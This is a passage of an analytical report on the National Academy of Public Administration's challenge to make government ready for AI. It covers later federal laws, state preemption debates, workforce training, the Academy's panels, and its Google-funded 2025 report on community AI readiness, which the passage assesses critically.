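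States and cities did more than the federal government. A dozen cities banned police from using facial recognition, and the National Academy of Public Administration's staff reported in 2021 that Baltimore had banned it in both the public and private sectors. They also reported that a Washington State law lets public agencies use it but requires them to test it for accuracy. Washington's approach would have answered one objection to the moratorium, that it would end useful projects along with harmful ones.

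### States and localities

The working group wanted federal, state and local officials to write an AI strategy together. GAO's summary lists no requirement to produce one. The White House science office must consult state and local officials, along with companies and universities, but that duty dates from the office's creation in 1976 and covers all of science and technology.

The main federal debate about states has instead been over whether to override their AI laws. Congress has twice failed to pass such a measure, according to *Patchwork or Consensus*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. The administration argues that a "patchwork" of state rules threatens innovation and national security, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, has cited 1,200 bills introduced in state legislatures. The think tank disputes the administration's case, replying that most bills fail.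 According to a Multistate.ai count it cites, states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. The think tank adds that just 26 became laws regulating AI directly.

This dispute is mostly about how states regulate companies, whereas the group was concerned with how states govern and use AI themselves. The federal government could override state regulation by law and still share its methods with state CIOs. States that still have no AI policy could use the OMB memoranda as a model, but the memoranda are instructions to federal agencies and provide no money or advice for anyone else.

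### Research spending

The working group's target of a 50 percent increase in federal funding for AI research had no starting year, so nobody can say for certain whether the government met it. HFES's *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Its First Quarter Recommendations*, a professional society's summary of the commission's advice, put existing funding at $1 billion. With that as a rough baseline, the target would be $1.5 billion, or somewhat more if unclassified defense research is included.

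The requirements that GAO collected do not show whether the government did what the working group recommended. Agencies must prioritize AI research, and NSF must fund a network of AI research institutes, but GAO's summary includes no minimum amount for either. It also does not mention the public policy role that the Fellows wanted the institutes to have.

### The federal AI workforce

Training is one area where the government has gone beyond the group's advice, which included no retraining for existing staff. The 2022 law on training purchasing staff requires OMB to provide a program that teaches them what AI can do and what its risks are. This training serves the Academy's original challenge, which included concern for employees whose work AI would change, better than the group's recommendations did.

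The five laws that GAO reviewed do not include an AI Scholarship-for-Service Act, but the idea behind the scholarship bill, S. 3901, is now part of federal law. NSF must review and update a federal AI scholarship-for-service program and publish information on how well the public sector recruits, hires and keeps its graduates. Of the agenda's specific proposals, this one most closely matches a later federal program. The match is poor evidence of the Academy's influence, though, because senators had introduced the bill nearly three months before the group endorsed it.

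Scholarships help only if the graduates stay in government. The Trump administration has cut the federal workforce since 2025, and NSF must report on the retention of scholarship holders but not of the AI specialists whom agencies already employed. Departures can badly hurt a small office such as CAISSI, which has lost two directors in four months along with other staff. Its acting head also runs NIST.

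## How was the challenge carried into the Academy's later work?

After the 2020 election, the Academy pursued the AI challenge mainly through talks and short articles. The Standing Panel on Technology Leadership kept meeting on the subject. The Academy's *Technology Leadership Standing Panel* (2021) announced a May session on federal AI with Lynne Parker, by then deputy chief technology officer at the White House science office, and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF.

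### Three Fellows on trust and priorities

In November 2021 the National Academy of Public Administration published three Fellows' answers to a question about AI. It had asked what federal, state and local leaders should do over the next few years to ease concerns about the trustworthiness and transparency of AI, how they could encourage innovation, and what they should put first. Each Fellow placed the responsibility on someone different.

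James Hendler, the computer scientist from the 2020 working group, wanted leaders to educate themselves and their staffs, and then the public, about what AI can and cannot do. Otherwise, he warned, vendors could sell governments products that are not really AI, or install AI where it does not belong, with "very tragic outcomes" in some cases. He advised governments to get their training from universities and other neutral organizations rather than vendors. His view had moved somewhat closer to that of his colleagues, since a year earlier he had doubted that the workforce needed much preparation.

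Alan Shark, who had chaired the working group, thought universities had already failed to meet the need for teaching on AI and technology leadership, and were weakest at interdisciplinary work. He concluded that governments would have to train their own staff, and could write requirements for programs and invite competitive bids. Both universities and the vendors Hendler wanted to keep out of the classroom could win those contracts.

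In a one-sentence answer, Lee Feldman suggested that NIST consider uniform standards for how local governments' vendors implement AI. His idea would place the smallest burden on individual officials, since a small town with no money for training could still require its suppliers to meet a federal standard. It also concerns purchasing, on which the 2020 agenda had made no recommendation. The Academy discussed purchasing again that month in a podcast with another Fellow, Soraya Correa, about AI tools in federal procurement.

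### The 2023 call to action

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the panel a new subject. On 4 May 2023 it held a meeting called "Generative AI and Time for a Time Out?", and on 17 May six Fellows published the Academy's *A Call to Action* (2023), based partly on that discussion. Shark and Theresa Pardo, who now co-chaired the panel, wrote it with Alan Balutis of the CIO Collective, David Bray of the Stimson Center, Daniel Chenok of the IBM Center for The Business of Government and Jerry Mechling of the Harvard Kennedy School.

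Despite the title of the meeting, the six did not ask for a pause. They made three demands:

- stop seeing new technologies as "just" technology problems, because they require organizations and society to change;
- do not leave AI to technologists alone, but involve many disciplines inside and outside government;
- combine the business habit of getting there fast with the public need to get there safely.

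The third demand contains the hardest question, which is what an agency should do when speed and safety conflict. "Make Government AI Ready" gave no rule for deciding. It also named no agency that should act and included a request that readers join a mailing list, so it was closer to an invitation than to a set of recommendations.

They based their case for urgency on the pace of computing. Computing productivity had risen a million times between 1970 and 2010, they wrote, and by 2030 computers should be a billion times more cost-effective than in 1970. The second figure follows if productivity keeps doubling every two years after 2010, as it did before. They also expected as many as half of current jobs to change enough to need new skills, but gave no source for that estimate.

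The six planned further posts on seven topics. The panel's own page, the Academy's *Technology Leadership*, lists most of what followed, and the Academy's *2024 Annual Congressional Report* (2024) records the webinar on elections:

| Planned topic | What appeared |
|---|---|
| AI services to citizens | Article, 7 September 2023 |
| AI-driven decision making | Article, 4 December 2023 |
| Ethics and AI governance | Article on restoring trust, 22 September 2023 |
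| Generative AI in government communications | Article, 23 October 2023 |
| AI, chatbots, comments and public rulemaking | Article on the regulatory process, 17 October 2023 |
| AI-enabled cybersecurity | Article, 8 October 2023 |
| AI and elections | No article on the panel's page; webinar, 12 June 2024 |

Five of the seven topics in the call clearly got an article, and the article on trust covers at least part of a sixth. The panel also added two subjects that the call had not listed, the workforce and public education. Bannan (2023), a professor of learning technologies at George Mason University, co-wrote an article on public education.

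The panel then took the material to a larger audience through an eight-part video series produced with GovExec, the publisher of *Government Executive*. The series ran from 23 October to 18 December 2023 and covered most of the same topics, including ethics and governance. The great majority of the speakers were Fellows. The series won an industry award, and GovExec and the Academy later made two more seasons.

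### What an AI-ready workforce would need

Shark's *Making Government AI-Ready Begins with an AI-Ready Workforce* (2023) is the Academy follow-up that deals most directly with the AI challenge. In the version published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023), he complained that people talked more about needing an AI-ready workforce than about how to get one. He argued that AI was too fast, too complex and too prone to mistakes and bias to leave to technologists, and that government still depended on people.

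He defined an AI-ready workforce as people with the skills, knowledge and mindset to work effectively with AI. In his view, current employees would need training, which could range from a required online course to a full certification program, and colleges should teach AI throughout their existing courses, including those in public administration and the humanities. He then listed ten qualities for employees who are not AI specialists, including data literacy, the critical thinking to judge whether an AI system's output is reliable, and resilience when automation changes a job.

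Shark corrected a weakness of the 2020 agenda by including current employees, for whom it had proposed no retraining. But he gave their training only one sentence. He spent much of the article on colleges, which he had dismissed two years earlier, and he now called changing their curriculum a "monumental challenge." He did not estimate costs or propose who should run the courses. Several of the ten qualities, such as creativity and adaptability, would help in almost any office job and are hard to test, so a manager could not use the list to tell whether a staff was ready.

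GovExec's video episode on the same subject, *NAPA*, divided the task more evenly between retraining current workers and preparing students. The Academy later released the discussion on its podcast as *Building an AI Ready Workforce*, with Shark and two Fellows from its panel on the public service.

### Panels without a study

In its fiscal 2024 report, the National Academy of Public Administration still used the Grand Challenges to present its work. It called them a "roadmap" and wrote that, nearly halfway through the decade, each one seemed prescient. Under the technology heading, it described an evaluation of NSF's directorate for technology and innovation and a review of central services at the National Institutes of Health, neither of which was a study of AI.

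The Academy's standing panels took up AI instead. In July 2024 the technology panel discussed what AI governance required and who should lead it, with speakers including Doug Robinson of NASCIO and the chief information officer of Massachusetts. The panel on executive organization heard from GAO's chief data scientist, and the panel on the public service made technology and AI one of its themes. These sessions cost little and drew on the Fellows' knowledge, but a paid study gives a team months to collect evidence. The Academy reported no paid study for the AI challenge that year, and it later did one for a technology company.

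### From AI-ready government to AI-ready communities

The National Academy of Public Administration planned a twelve-month study for Google in three phases: case studies, a white paper with a readiness framework, and public events. The Academy begins its description of the project with the AI challenge and then turns to local economies. It says cities and counties must deal with the challenge's four concerns if they want to benefit from AI.

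The result was *Bringing AI to Main Street* (2025), which the Academy released on 15 September. The Academy scheduled a panel for the next day at Google's Washington office, with Senator Mike Rounds, co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, among the speakers (National Academy of Public Administration, 2025).

The report is about community AI readiness, which the Academy defined as a community's "capacity to adopt, adapt to, and benefit from AI technologies". The community includes businesses, residents, schools and civic organizations as well as government. The aim is to help the whole local economy use AI productively, and attracting AI companies is only part of that. The Academy argued that some organizations cannot adopt AI on their own, so a town that wants the benefits has to support them.

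The 2019 challenge focused on agencies as users of AI, while the Google report describes local leaders mainly as "enablers" who help others use it by arranging internet access, training and data. This change in government's role fits two of the original aims, spreading the benefits of AI to everyone and handling questions between sectors, but it puts less emphasis on the inner workings of agencies.

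The choice of cases shows the same shift. At least nine of the 15 cases in the summary table are about private companies. The Academy wrote at length about the case closest to the original challenge, Montgomery County, Maryland, but left it out of the table. The county set up an AI center, trained its employees and began rewriting job descriptions. Within two months, a chatbot cut the average hold time on the county's information line from five minutes to two, and the share of callers who gave up fell from 25 to 11 percent.

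### How the framework works

The Academy organized its advice around four support structures:

- **Technological infrastructure:** broadband and fiber networks, electric power, cloud computing and cybersecurity.
- **Workforce development:** programs that teach workers new skills or improve the ones they have.
- **Open data:** public datasets that computers can read, with personal details removed.
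- **Local government guidance:** clear guidelines for ethical use, in line with state and national frameworks.

Local leaders can use three feedback mechanisms to decide which of these to work on. The first is asset mapping, an inventory of what the community already has. The second is public engagement through surveys, focus groups and town halls, which brings in what residents and businesses know. The third is data that government already holds, such as economic statistics and requests for help.

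Leaders then set requirements, design a service, develop and test it, run a pilot, gather feedback and repeat the cycle. This approach comes from software development, where teams release a basic working version early and improve it. For example, a county might learn from a survey that its shopkeepers don't know which AI tools to trust. It could offer a short course to twenty of them, ask what helped, and revise the course before paying for a larger one. Working this way limits the damage from a mistake, which matters when the technology may change before a five-year plan is half finished. It suits training better than power lines or fiber networks, which a county cannot build in small trial versions.

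The Academy also included a self-assessment checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. This improves on the 2019 challenge, which had no measure of readiness. But the checklist has no scores or thresholds, and it takes an engineer to answer a question such as whether the power grid is "reliable and scalable for AI workloads." It also has no heading for local government guidance, the fourth support structure, and no question about bias or about explaining decisions to the public, so a community could answer yes to every question without addressing the Academy's original concerns.

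The body of the report covers guidance better. It describes an ethics policy in Tempe, Arizona, that requires a review of the city's AI systems twice a year, and a registry in San José, California, that helps officials find vendors whose practices match the city's values.

### One case: a meat supplier in Chicago

The first case is a Chicago company with 21 employees that sells meat to restaurants, hotels and country clubs. Customers used to phone in their orders during business hours, and an employee typed each one into the company's management software. Staff dealt with voicemails and emails the next day.

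The company then adopted an outside firm's ordering platform. Customers can order through an app, and the AI system transcribes voicemails and emails and puts them in a queue. An employee checks and accepts each order, and every ten minutes the system sends the accepted orders to be printed. It learns from employees' corrections and a customer's past purchases, so it can identify which kind of sirloin a restaurant means.

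According to the report's table, reviewing messages now takes 20 minutes, down from 90 to 120 minutes. The system's accuracy rose from 75 percent at the start to between 80 and 90 percent.

The accuracy figures compare the AI system only with its own earlier performance. The Academy gave no error rate for the employees who used to enter orders by hand, so the case shows that the platform saved time but not that it made fewer mistakes than people. If accuracy means the share of orders without a mistake, staff must still correct between one in ten and one in five. The Academy also gave no figures for the platform's cost or its effect on sales and jobs, although the case appears in a report on economic growth. Readers cannot check the story because the Academy named neither company and its bibliography has no evident source for it.

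### How far to trust the report

Google sells cloud computing and AI, and it paid for a report that encourages communities to adopt both. Three of the 15 rows in the table link to Google's web pages. Text boxes describe Google's $1 billion for AI education, its support for training electrical workers and its clean energy plans in Virginia. The Academy acknowledged that data centers strain old power grids but did not discuss how they might affect residents' electricity bills. It also did not say how it chose the cases or whether Google reviewed drafts.

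The bibliography also includes success stories from the technology companies Salesforce, Sage and Upstart about customers who appear in the cases. Companies rarely publish stories about failed projects, so cases based on these sources can show that a result is possible but not how typical it is.

Some of the figures also have explanations besides AI. A Hawaii resort's sales rose 40 percent after it adopted AI, but it had also renovated its buildings in 2020 and 2021. A Kansas City bank raised its personal lending from $500,000 to $12 million a month with an AI system that assesses credit risk, but it had deliberately started small and had many new deposits to lend after the pandemic. The summary that opens the case mistakenly gives the later monthly figure as $3 million.

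The National Academy of Public Administration acknowledged some of these limits. It wrote that evidence linking AI to productivity gains in whole organizations "remains limited" and that much of it is self-reported. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of 3,870 small businesses, for example, 86 percent of respondents agreed that AI had improved their operations. The stronger studies it cited are about individual workers, and a town cannot work out its economic growth from such results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for instance, found that an AI assistant helped 5,179 customer support agents resolve 14 percent more issues an hour, with a 34 percent gain for the least skilled and little change for the most experienced.

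The Academy was also careful about forecasts. It cited both an optimistic estimate, that AI could add 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034, and a cautious one, that it could raise GDP by only 0.93 to 1.56 percent in total over a decade. It warned that national projections "do not translate well to the local level" because many towns depend on a few industries such as tourism. The usual local forecasting software would not help either, since it holds technology constant.

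Five people, all Fellows according to the report, oversaw the work. They included two former city managers, a former World Bank director and Nick Hart, who had worked on the federal commission for evidence-based policy. They had the experience to challenge weak claims, and the report's caution may be partly due to them. None of their biographies mentions a job at Google, but one of the five, Costis Toregas, advises the council of Montgomery County, whose program the report praises.

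The main weakness is in the argument for readiness. The Academy wrote that communities that invest early are "more likely to benefit" from AI, which is plausible, but no case compares a prepared community with a similar unprepared one. The Academy reasonably hedged by noting that digital training and better internet access are worth having even if AI falls short of expectations.

Much of this caution disappeared when others promoted the report. Route Fifty's headline, *Municipalities that prepare for AI reap greater benefits, report finds*, presented an expectation as a finding. James-Christian Blockwood, the Academy's president, and Marcus Jadotte, a Google Cloud vice president, called the report "the blueprint" for local leaders in *Bringing AI to Main Street*, a post on Google's policy website with the same title as the report. The report had warned that there was no single roadmap. Giugale,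 one of the five overseers, wrote that AI would make everyone more efficient and that there was "No question about it", though he also advised communities to choose short projects they could test.

In 2021, Hendler advised governments to learn about AI from organizations that were not vendors. The Academy is such an organization, but a vendor funded this work. Local officials can still use the framework and the checklist, as long as they look elsewhere for evidence that a particular tool is worth buying.

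### The Grand Challenges under a new president

Blockwood had succeeded Teresa Gerton as president by the time the Google report came out. The Academy's project description still presented the work as a response to the AI challenge, but neither the press release, which quotes Blockwood, nor his post with Jadotte mentions the Grand Challenges. Both refer to local growth and opportunity.

*AI Services to Citizens in 2023 and Beyond* (2023), one of the follow-ups to the call to action, still carried the tag "Make Government AI Ready" on the Academy's website after an update in May 2026. The Academy updated several other old pages that month, which looks more like site maintenance than a new effort on AI.

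Under Blockwood, the Academy therefore still uses the Grand Challenges at least to label its work. In fiscal 2024, under Gerton, it also used them as headings in its report to Congress. A tag on an old article is not enough to establish whether the challenges still guide the choice of new projects, and it provides little information about the Academy's work on AI in 2026.
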